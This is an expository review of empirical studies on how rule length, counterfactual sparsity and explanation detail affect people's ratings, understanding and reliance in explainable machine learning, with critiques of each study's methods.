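People may also misread the word "and". In "He invited friends and colleagues", it can include guests who were only one or the other. When Hertwig and colleagues asked people to shade diagrams to show how they had understood "and" in the Linda problem, about a quarter shaded everyone in either group. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each added condition makes it cover more cases, when adding a condition can never increase the number.

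The last column of the earlier table shows the results of a test of this explanation. Participants in the second experiment also answered questions in which one rule's conditions could not all be true together, and they were supposed to prefer the other rule. Among those who passed this check, the preference for longer rules disappeared for quality of living and was somewhat smaller for mushrooms. Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that misreading "and" explains part of the preference.

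But the test also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the initial quiz rose from 11% to 31% for quality of living and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who remained were probably more careful readers, who may rely less on length even without the test. The questions may also have taught participants to be suspicious of extra conditions.

Other biases in the review are more speculative as explanations, because Kliegr and colleagues take them from general psychology and do not test them on rules. For example, they suggest that people may like a redundant condition because they value information even when it can't affect a decision. The weak evidence effect, however, could favour shorter rules. Adding weak evidence for a conclusion can make people believe it less, so a rule with one strong condition might seem more convincing than the same rule with a weak one added.

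The rules in most pairs were about equally reliable, but participants couldn't see this. They could reasonably have guessed that the extra conditions made the longer rule more accurate. To show that the preference is a mistake, researchers would need to tell people that two rules have the same confidence and support and see whether they still choose the longer one. Fürnkranz and colleagues revealed these numbers only for films, where people had shown no preference for longer rules.

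## Counterfactual explanations: automatic scores against human ratings

Like many programs that learn rules, programs that generate counterfactual explanations favour simplicity. Most reward an altered input for staying close to the original, and many also reward it for changing few features. Researchers then score the results on the same two properties, so a high score shows that the search worked but not that people find the explanation good. Several studies have compared these scores with people's ratings, their choices and the counterfactuals people produce themselves.

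### How a program finds a counterfactual

Many methods build on an approach that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Given an input $x$, such as a refused loan application, the program looks for an altered input $x'$ that minimises a cost such as

$$(f(x') - y')^2 + \lambda \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

Here $f(x')$ is the model's output for the altered application, such as the probability of approval, and $y'$ is the output the applicant wants. The first term is large while the model would still reject the application. The second is the distance between the original and altered applications, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how much the feature typically varies. Dividing by it puts dollars of debt and years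 in a job on a common scale.

The distance is a proximity score, and lower is better. Minimizing the sum of absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged, even though the formula doesn't count changed features. Wachter and colleagues wanted most features unchanged because changes to a few features are easier to communicate and understand. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, likewise says that the change must be simple enough for a person to understand.

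An example shows why the sum favours few changes. Suppose the bank's model adds up points, and our applicant needs five more for approval. She could gain them through three of her six features.

| Feature | Points gained | Typical variation (MAD) | Points per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest account | 1 per extra year | 6 years | 6 |
| Recent credit applications | 1.5 for each one fewer | 2 applications | 3 |
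| Years in current job | 1 per extra year | 2 years | 2 |

Increasing the account's age gives the most points per unit of distance, so the program gets all five points by adding five years. This is a distance of 5/6, or 0.83, and any mixture with the other features would increase the distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, which squares the differences, the program would change all three features, making the account 3.7 years older, adding five months in the job and removing 0.6 credit applications.

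### Five years or one

The program would therefore tell the applicant that the bank would have approved her if her oldest account had been nine years old instead of four. This explanation is true of the model, and it has the best possible sparsity score because only one feature changes. But she can only make the account older by waiting, and her other features will not stay the same while she waits.

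Suppose the model counts only credit applications from the past twelve months, and the applicant has made two. If she keeps her job and applies for no more credit for a year, her account and her time in the job each gain a year, and the two applications no longer count. That gives her 1 + 1 + 3 points, which is enough. This counterfactual changes three features at a distance of 1.67, twice that of the other, so it scores worse on both sparsity and distance. But if she followed the sparser explanation, she would wait five years for a loan she could have had after one.

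The scores go wrong here because they penalize each feature change separately, as if she could change one feature without changing the others. All three changes follow from one decision to wait.

Changing features separately can also produce unrealistic records. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) used log-likelihood to estimate how closely altered records resembled the real ones in the Adult dataset, with higher values meaning a closer resemblance. The DiCE method changed 2.2 features on average, and its records had a median log-likelihood of −24,752. Growing Spheres changed 14 features and had a median of 345. A sparse counterfactual can therefore be very unlike anyone in the data, although the comparison doesn't show that sparsity caused the gap, because the methods also differ in other ways.

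Researchers have since added other goals to the search, such as staying near real data, but the older scores remain in use. *FlowCF*, a method paper from October 2026, reports the share of features changed and the average distance moved.

### Seven metrics and 85 explanations

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They used three public datasets, for predicting whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven obesity categories a person falls into, and whether a patient has heart disease. They generated all the counterfactuals with a single method and selected 85: 30 about mushrooms, 30 about obesity and 25 about heart disease. They then calculated seven metrics for each one.

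| Metric | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes |
| Closeness | Average distance from the altered input to its five nearest neighbours in the training data |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | Probability of the new outcome according to the model, multiplied by its probability according to a second model |
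| Trust score | How much nearer the altered input is to examples of its new class than to those of any other |
| Completeness | How much of the credit held by the five most important features belongs to features that changed |

The trust score does not measure people's trust. Changing more features in a counterfactual can raise completeness but never lower it, so completeness conflicts with sparsity.

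The 167 participants each saw 12 explanations, shown as tables with the changed features highlighted. They used a four-point scale to rate whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. Every explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. The five ratings were closely related, so Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into a combined quality score.

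Across all 85 explanations, six of the seven metrics, including sparsity and proximity, had almost no correlation with the combined score (|r| < 0.1). Only the trust score correlated significantly with it (r = 0.31, p = .004), and it accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in ratings.

Some correlations within individual datasets were stronger than the weak overall figures. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity all correlated negatively with satisfaction, sufficiency of detail and the combined score, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, diversity, completeness and the trust score correlated positively with several ratings, from 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlations were significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but fuller explanations for obesity.

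This conclusion depends on which way the scale ran. Participants answered from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a low number was a good rating. The paper does not mention reversing the numbers before calculating the correlations. The average ratings it reports look unreversed, because understandability has the lowest average (1.87), and it would be surprising if people rated these explanations worse on understandability than on satisfaction. If the correlations use the same numbers, people preferred more and larger changes for mushrooms, and higher trust scores went with worse ratings.

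The main finding holds either way. Diversity correlated with ratings in opposite directions for mushrooms and obesity, so a developer who used it to predict ratings in the same way for both would be wrong about one of them.

### Predicting ratings from several metrics

Papers on counterfactual methods usually report several metrics, which together might predict human ratings better than any one alone. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics, using five kinds of statistical model to predict each rating. They tested each model on explanations it had not learned from and measured its success by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for always guessing the average rating.

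Most models predicted ratings less accurately than guessing the average rating would. The mean $R^2$ was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best type of model. The paper's example, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, had better results. Random forests had a positive $R^2$ for 95 of the 127 combinations of metrics, and the best combination, which used three metrics, reached 0.33. That result is probably partly due to luck, since it was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations. Adding metrics beyond three or four made the predictions worse.

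These results are good evidence that no combination of the metrics closely reproduces people's ratings, but the metrics may still contain some useful information. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the researchers could reliably detect only strong relationships, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.40. A model trained on 20 explanations and tested on five can easily do worse than guessing even when a moderate relationship exists.

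The human ratings may also have contained little variation for the metrics to predict. The combined scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale, and individual raters agreed poorly. The method that generated the counterfactuals was designed to keep them close to the original and typical of the new class, so it probably excluded many of the bad explanations that a metric might have caught.

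An automatic score can track human ratings in a narrower setting. In 2022, *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations* introduced a complexity metric for explanations of one family of rule-based models. The metric's scores correlated well with how informative, relevant and readable participants found the explanations. It was designed to estimate perceived complexity, whereas sparsity and proximity were first used to search for counterfactuals.

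### What satisfied people

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used human ratings instead of calculated scores to study what people's satisfaction depends on. 206 people rated 30 counterfactual scenarios on eight measures: overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, fairness, complexity and understandability. The researchers excluded ten people who failed quality checks, then used the other seven measures to predict satisfaction.

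The table shows how much predicted satisfaction, on a six-point scale, changes when one rating rises by a point and the others stay the same.

| Rating | All seven ratings included | Without feasibility and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.362 | |
| Feasibility | 0.358 | |
| Completeness | 0.170 | 0.413 |
| Complexity | 0.080 | 0.096 |
| Consistency | 0.067 | 0.322 |
| Fairness | 0.017 | 0.182 |
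| Understandability | −0.069 | −0.082 |

Feasibility meant that the person could realistically make the changes, and trust meant believing that the changes would bring about the promised outcome. All seven ratings together explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five explained 58%.

One scenario shows how feasibility differs from sparsity. In it, a 31-year-old divorced woman who works 20 hours a week learns that she would need a bachelor's degree, rather than her high-school education, to earn an above-average salary. Only one feature changes, so the explanation is perfectly sparse, but the change would take her years. She might also doubt that she could earn that much on 20 hours a week, even with a degree.

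Human ratings predicted satisfaction much better than the calculated metrics did in Liedeker and colleagues' study, but the comparison favors the ratings. The same person gave all eight ratings of a scenario, so someone who liked it overall could rate it higher on everything. Domnich and colleagues also found groups of people who generally gave high or low ratings, so one of a person's ratings is a good predictor of another. Their predictions held up on scenarios that the model had not seen ($R^2$ of about 0.72), but the same people had rated those scenarios too. On the other hand, the researchers had altered some scenarios to make their quality vary more, which gave any predictor more variation to detect.

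Participants rated complexity on a separate scale from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the desired level. Domnich and colleagues describe complexity as partly independent of the other qualities and suggest that more detail need not reduce satisfaction. But their charts show that satisfied ratings clustered near 0 and dissatisfied ones were more common at the extremes. A straight line can't represent that pattern. Suppose satisfaction averages 5 at a complexity of 0, 4 at −1 and +1, and 3 at −2 and +2. If ratings fall equally often on both sides, the correlation is exactly zero, even though satisfaction depends heavily on complexity. The small coefficient of 0.080 therefore doesn't mean that people are indifferent to complexity.

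A rating of 0 also does not indicate how many features the explanation changed. Two people could both rate the level of detail as just right even if one prefers two changed features and the other prefers five.

### One, two or three features

*An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, by Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment that varied the number of features directly. It distinguishes dimensional complexity, the number of features in an explanation, from structural complexity, which depends on the explanation's form. The simplest form is a plain explanation ("because X, the prediction is P"), followed by a counterfactual. The most complex adds an "even if" clause: even if one feature had been different, the prediction would have stayed the same.

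The 280 participants judged one-, two- or three-feature explanations of credit decisions, using the same five questions as the later study. Each person saw only one form. The table shows the approximate share who answered positively about understandability and detail.

| | Understandable | Sufficiently detailed |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | under 75% | 35% |
| Two features | over 80% | 50% |
| Three features | over 80%, slightly below two | 60% |
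| Plain explanation | 70% | 40% |
| Counterfactual | 75% | 40% |
| Counterfactual with "even if" | 70% | over 50% |

Liedeker and colleagues call medium complexity, meaning two features, a "sweet spot" where explanations do best overall. Their clearest result is that one feature was too few. The evidence that three were too many is much weaker, because understandability fell only slightly from two to three and ratings of detail were still rising. The reported tests also show only that there was a difference somewhere among the three lengths, which doesn't establish that two features beat three. The paper reports about 75% for the most understandable combinations of form and length, which is hard to reconcile with over 80% for two-feature explanations overall.

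The effect of length also depended on the form of explanation. Plain explanations became more understandable with each added feature, counterfactuals stayed about the same, and those with "even if" became less understandable. A reader already tracking two hypothetical changes may find it harder to take in a third feature, so the best number of features may differ between forms. The 2026 results suggest that it may also depend on the subject, since the metrics related to ratings very differently for mushrooms and obesity.

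### Drawing the rotor blades

Researchers can also check whether people want small changes by looking at the counterfactuals people make themselves. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread. The students used a simple drawing tool to edit each image so the network would label it correctly. The researchers also used four counterfactual methods to edit the same images.

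Three of the methods, including the one based on Wachter and colleagues' formula, made significantly smaller edits than the students. The fourth method's edits were about as large as the students' or larger, depending on the measure. Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes needed. Their edits were smaller than the other half's, but still larger than those of the three methods.

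The students' digits were also clearer examples of the right number. On one measure of how confidently the network recognised the edited image, they averaged 0.94, compared with 0.62 for the minimal-edit method's digits. In a pilot with sketches, five people added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had labelled a mushroom. The automatic methods that produced an answer changed a few pixels by too little for people to notice.

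Editing a helicopter's rotor blades changes many pixels but only one part, so whether the edit is sparse depends on which of these we count. Similarly, the applicant's year of waiting changes three features but is one action. Delaney and colleagues say that people changed few meaningful parts, so people's edits may be better evidence against measuring sparsity in pixels than against the idea that people want few changes.

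The students may also have made large edits for reasons unrelated to explanation. Their task was to help the program label the image correctly, and since they couldn't see the network's decision boundaries, it made sense to go well past them. A drawing tool also makes it hard to alter pixels faintly. The students never saw the machine's versions, so the experiment shows what people produce but not which explanation they would choose.

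The researchers averaged all the students' edits of an image before comparing them with a method's single edit. Averaging can't have exaggerated the size of the edits, because an average image is never further from the original than the individual images are on average. But it may have made the students' digits look more typical than any single drawing did.

### A single value or a range

The counterfactuals so far each give one target value, such as a debt of $9,000. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as $7,000 to $9,500. The range contains more information, but the number of changed features is the same for both.

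*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations of refused loans that gave single values with explanations that gave ranges. The 252 participants answered twelve questions, such as which change would most likely lead to approval and whether a new application would succeed. Participants who saw ranges got an average of 9.24 questions right, while those who saw single values got 5.46. The participants who saw ranges were also more satisfied and trusted the algorithm's decisions somewhat more.

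The ranges guaranteed approval for any application inside them, so participants could check a new application against the limits. Participants who saw single values had to guess whether an application was close enough. Ranges are also more useful in real life, because few applicants will end up with exactly the income or debt an explanation names.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues found less difference between types of explanation in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (April 2026). They asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with help from an AI model. One group received no explanation, and the others received feature importance scores, single-value counterfactuals or intervals. When participants could see the AI's prediction, only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. But the single-value group came close to significance (p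 = .079), and the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The abstract's claim that the results "clearly show the superiority" of intervals is therefore too strong.

Their test of understanding is also questionable, because participants could have made smaller errors by staying close to the AI's prediction, without learning how the model worked. A later round tested understanding more directly by asking people to say what the AI would predict before they saw its answer, and no group did significantly better than another.

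Röber and colleagues measured demonstrated trust by letting participants choose between the AI's estimate and their own. The interval group chose the AI's estimate significantly more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when three of the ten features were hidden. Participants generally made smaller errors when they chose the AI's estimate. The researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy, so the result can't show whether intervals help people notice when the AI is wrong.

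Proximity predicts satisfaction badly, but it may still help people learn. VanNostrand and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues, people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones. A developer who dropped proximity as a criterion might lose this benefit.

### Sparsity as a measure of effort

A defender of the scores could say that satisfaction is the wrong test because a refused applicant needs recourse, a way to get a different decision. A counterfactual that changes little should be easy to carry out, whether or not she finds it satisfying. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) makes this argument for sparsity, saying that fewer changes are less of a burden on someone who has to follow medical advice. *RecourseBench* (2026) prefers sparse recourse because it is "cognitively and operationally simpler", which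 combines the argument about effort with Wachter and colleagues' original argument about understanding.

The objection limits what the ratings can show. Nobody can turn a poisonous mushroom into an edible one, so ratings of explanations for mushroom classifications don't measure recourse. People also have little to reverse after seeing an advertisement or being granted a loan, and Ramon and colleagues found counterfactuals unpopular in both cases. Liedeker and colleagues did not ask participants whether anyone could act on the suggested changes, and they suggest studying this next.

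But if the scores are meant to measure effort, they should at least match people's judgments of which changes are easier to make. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 people who chose between pairs of counterfactuals for refused loans. Their choices matched the proximity score in about 64% of cases and the sparsity score in about 69%.

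Choudhury and colleagues treat these figures as a failure, though both are above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had made their own estimates of how hard each feature was to change, and picked only pairs in which those estimates disagreed with ordinary proximity. Participants followed the estimates 36% of the time, so ordinary proximity matched their choices better than the researchers' estimates did.

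The guess probably failed because people differ in which changes they would rather make. One participant would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government one than asked for a smaller loan. Others chose an option only because the alternative required an impossibly large change. In a second study of 41 participants, Choudhury and colleagues estimated how hard each person found each feature to change and limited how far each feature could reasonably move. Their model predicted 84% of choices, but they designed it using what they learned in that study, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

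Other evidence supports this. According to Choudhury and colleagues, Tominaga and colleagues found in 2024 that people's willingness to accept a recourse did not correlate with its proximity or sparsity. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators acted for 100 invented users. In 57% of cases they preferred a method that accounts for users' likely costs, in 25% they preferred a standard method, and in the rest they had no preference. But the annotators were told each user's preferences, which made the test easier than asking people about their own lives.

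Researchers know that distance is a rough measure of effort. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) lets people specify which features they can change and which they would rather not, but it still reports straight-line distance as its measure of effort because other papers do, and it leaves better measures to future work.

The objection is right that a recourse score should measure effort, but a count of changed features measures it only roughly. Feasibility was also one of the two best predictors of satisfaction in Domnich and colleagues' data, which suggests that a better measure of effort would also bring the scores closer to people's ratings. One improvement would be to count the actions someone has to take instead of the features that change. The applicant's year of waiting would then score 1, the same as the nine-year-old account, and the two would be ranked by how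 long each takes.

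## When added detail helps or hurts understanding and decisions

To test whether extra detail helps people, and not just whether they like it, researchers have to set tasks that people can get wrong, such as describing how a system works, predicting its output, correcting its mistakes or recognising what an explanation leaves out. Extra detail helped with some of these tasks, made others harder and often took more time.

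### Explaining a playlist

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the completeness and soundness of explanations for music recommendations. Soundness, which is close to faithfulness, is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system.

Their recommender first found 15 Last.fm listeners whose tastes resembled the participant's and picked artists those listeners played. It then used 100 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of songs, to predict which songs by those artists the participant would like. This process was the same for everyone, and only the explanations changed.

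The soundest explanations described all 100 trees and showed a few of them. The medium-soundness version showed a single tree trained to imitate the 100, and the least sound version showed a tree with only one feature. Every participant saw the list of song features and at least five of the similar listeners. More complete versions added more listeners and the system's certainty, and the most complete also included a diagram of the whole process.

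Kulesza and colleagues had 17 people without a background in computer science listen to up to eight recommended songs each, and after every song a researcher asked why the system had chosen it. They scored each person's mental model by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. People with the fullest and soundest explanations had three of the top four scores, while most of those with medium explanations were near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest and soundest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to be a good compromise.

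Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. But most members of the group given complete but unsound explanations also scored low, so completeness alone does not seem to have been enough. This is partly due to the study's design, because someone shown a tree with one feature has little chance of learning that the system combines many. With about four people in each group, these patterns are only suggestive.

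More complete explanations also made people more likely to think that reading them was worth the effort. Very unsound explanations oversimplified the system, yet they took more mental effort to use, and people lost trust in them. However, a researcher questioned these participants about each song. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Bunt and colleagues in which people who could not control a system had very little interest in any explanation of it.

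### Seconds per line

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much different kinds of complexity slowed people down. They wrote sets of rules by hand to resemble those a computer might learn. The rules didn't come from an actual model, so lengthening the explanation also made the supposed model larger.

The rules described which meals or medicines suited aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. For example, an alien might want dairy or vegetables in certain weather and moods. Participants used the rules for three tasks: choosing a suitable recommendation (simulation), checking one that the system had supposedly made (verification), and deciding whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference (a counterfactual question).

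Lage and colleagues ran three experiments on meals and three on medicines, with 150 recruits in each. They analyzed data from 367 of the 900 recruits and excluded the rest, mostly for failing the practice questions. The table shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to the response time for correct answers.

| Added complexity | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 (p < .001) | 1.0 (p = .003) |
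| One more item in each rule's output | 2.4 (p < .001) | 1.6 (p = .038) |
| One more concept | 6.0 (p < .001) | 5.9 (p < .001) |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 13.0 (p < .001) | 7.9 (p < .001) |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 (p = .25) | 0.9 (p = .46) |

A concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. At these rates, going from two lines to ten adds eight or nine seconds, and going from one concept to five adds about 24.

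Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts slow people most, followed by length, and suggest that developers focus on these two rather than on avoiding repetition. But the comparison between concepts and length was uneven. Participants could skip lines that did not apply to their alien, but the researchers made sure they had to work through every concept. A concept that readers could skip might slow them by much less than six seconds.

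Giving a concept a name and a single definition slowed people down, perhaps because they had to look up the definition and then find the rule that used it. The researchers had expected this to make people faster by keeping the rules short. Lage and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster. A loan officer might therefore work faster with a rule about "overstretched borrowers" if she already uses the term, but more slowly if the model's developer invented it.

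None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. Participants knew that accuracy came first and speed second, so they seem to have taken longer instead of making more mistakes. Lage and colleagues expect that under a time limit, people would make errors instead of slowing down. Participants also rated longer explanations as harder to use, but eight extra lines raised the difficulty rating by only about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Because faster work meant a higher hourly rate, concern about pay may explain some of this increase.

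### Did the subject or the task matter?

The effects were largely the same for meals and medicines. Lage and colleagues found 21 effects that were significant for at least one of the two topics. Nineteen went in the same direction for both, and the other two were unclear for one topic. Thirteen of the 21 were effects of the task people were doing, but the eight that concerned the explanation itself all went in the same direction for both topics.

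According to the paper's text, longer explanations significantly slowed people only when the subject was meals, but the results table shows this only for medicines. Three other statements in the text conflict with the tables in the same way, so the labels are probably reversed in either the text or the tables. This matters little because the estimates for the two subjects are similar.

The task changed how long people took. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and got more of them wrong. But the same kinds of complexity seemed to slow people on every task. Lage and colleagues judged this from charts, because they had assumed in their statistical model that an extra line added the same number of seconds whatever the task.

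These results count against the idea that every setting needs its own rules about complexity. They are weaker evidence that purpose doesn't matter, because the settings were very similar. The medicine questions were reworded meal questions, and all three tasks involved applying rules to a single alien. Someone auditing the rules for unfair treatment would have to read every line, including those that Lage and colleagues' participants could skip.

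### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2021) tested whether simpler, more visible models help people make decisions. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model.

The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw how much each feature added to the price, and others did not. Everyone saw the values of all eight features for each apartment. The larger model gave bathrooms and floor area the same weights as the smaller one, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models predicted the same rounded price.

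In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then made their own estimate. Those who saw the inside of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best (p < .001). They could do this by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In a pilot for a later experiment, people made a first estimate before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen these weights made first estimates closer to the prediction, which suggests that they had learned the weights.

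Showing people how a model worked helped them predict its output when the model was small, but not when it had eight weights to combine. People who saw inside the eight-feature model made larger errors in predicting its output than the other three groups combined, both in the first experiment and in a second with 750 people and lower prices. An unplanned analysis showed that this group also made the largest errors in estimating prices.

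However, being able to predict the small model did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people who saw inside the two-feature model gave estimates about as far from their model's predictions as people with the eight-feature black box did (p = .50 and p = .63 in the first two experiments). Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a smaller difference could have gone undetected.

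A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far participants moved towards the model's prediction. If $u_1$ is someone's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ her final estimate, the weight she gives to the advice is

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}.$$

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, giving it a weight of 0.5. Again, the small visible model had no significant advantage over the large hidden one (p = .205).

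### One bedroom, three bathrooms

The researchers also included apartments that the models overpriced, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models add $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000.

People who could see the weights were worse at correcting this mistake, even though the number that caused it was on their screens. Their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people with a black box (p = .003 in the first experiment and p < .001 in the second). For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, there was no significant difference in how closely people followed the model.

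Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the model's numbers to notice the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants had priced every apartment themselves before seeing any model, and those who then saw the weights did no worse than those who didn't. The researchers tested their suspicion in a fourth experiment with 800 people, warning some of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made unwarned people worse at correcting the prediction for two unusual apartments (p < .001 for both), but the difference was not significant among those who were warned (p = .996 and p = .101).

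Information overload could explain the results, but they don't establish it. If overload were the cause, people should have been much worse at catching the mistake with eight visible weights than with two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which gave people little to read. People may instead have found the price more convincing once they could see how it added up. The warning would help in either case, because it gave them a reason to doubt the price.

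What a developer should do depends on the cause. A shorter explanation should help if the problem is overload, but a shorter and clearer explanation could make things worse if the problem is that a visible calculation looks convincing. Asking people for their own estimate first, or flagging unusual cases, might help with either problem.

Seeing the model's weights hindered people estimating the price of one apartment but helped the researchers find a fault in the model. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which would have been harder to discover with a black box.

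### Explanations and reliance

Other studies have found that people may rely more on a system after reading its explanations, yet make no better decisions. Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of clinical decision support, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but lowered trust.

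Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence increased over the three stages, although the explanation did not improve their accuracy. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm from the explanations.

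*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions shown with a language model's explanation. People who saw explanations followed the AI more often, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. They were slowest with the most persuasive explanations. The breakdown by correct and incorrect predictions was exploratory. The explanations also differed in style, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

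These results don't show that shorter explanations would lead to better decisions. The 2026 experiments compared AI answers with an explanation to AI answers without one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did compare small and large models, and the small, visible model helped people simulate it but didn't improve their decisions.

### What people read into an easy explanation

An explanation can be short because the model is small or because the explanation omits parts of the model. The two-feature display showed all of a small model, so people who learned its two weights could predict every price. The one-feature tree in Kulesza and colleagues' study was short because it stood in for 100 larger trees, and anyone who relied on it would have misunderstood the recommender.

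Readers may not notice what is missing. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a study that reached its journal version in 2024, asked 200 people in Britain about explanations of a model that predicts the risk of chronic disease. They compared four types of explanation without varying the length of any one type:

- the model itself, as a decision tree or as an equation with a table of weights
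- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a chart of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary (a decision surface)
- a counterfactual

For each type of explanation, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it couldn't. For example, the bar chart showed how much the model used body mass index and insulin, but not whether higher values would raise the predicted risk. Someone who said that higher values would raise it was inferring more than the chart showed.

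The table shows how often people answered correctly. The percentages marked "about" are calculated from the study's regression results.

| Explanation | Understood what it showed | Recognised what it did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Someone guessing at random would recognise the missing information a third of the time. People did worse than this with three of the four explanations, so they were probably drawing conclusions rather than guessing. Those who misread the feature importance chart or the model itself were also significantly more confident than those who recognised its limits, but this was not true for the other two explanations.

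Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more likely to mislead. The comparison between counterfactuals and the two charts supports this, since people understood the counterfactuals less well but overinterpreted them less often. The comparison with the model itself adds little support. People found the model as hard to understand as the counterfactuals, but they recognised its limits about as rarely as those of the charts, with no significant difference. The conclusion also applies to types of explanation rather than to individual people, as participants who understood more of what the explanations showed were not significantly worse at recognising what was missing.

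The answer options could have produced part of the pattern. "Cannot infer" was always wrong for the first kind of statement and always right for the second. If an explanation confused people and they chose "cannot infer" more often as a result, their score would have fallen on the first kind and risen on the second without them becoming more aware of the explanation's limits. Xuan and colleagues checked whether less confident people chose this answer more often and found only a small difference. But that check compared people with one another, so it doesn't show whether counterfactuals led people to choose "cannot infer" more often than charts did.

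People were more likely to recognise the limits of explanations for the equation, which used seven features, than for the decision tree, which used three. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may assume too much when a model looks simple. But the two models also differ in kind, so the number of features may not be the reason.

These results support keeping a complete account of a small model short when someone has to predict the model's output, since brevity saves time and makes the model easier to simulate. They give less support to shortening an explanation by leaving information out. The applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with $6,000 less debt may conclude that debt was the only problem and never find out about her missed payments. But giving her the whole model might not correct this, since half of Xuan and colleagues' participants misunderstood what the full model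 showed.

### Adding a second explanation

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second explanation chosen to prevent the most likely misreading of the first. Xuan and colleagues doubt that listing everything an explanation omits would work, because the list would be long and might overwhelm people.

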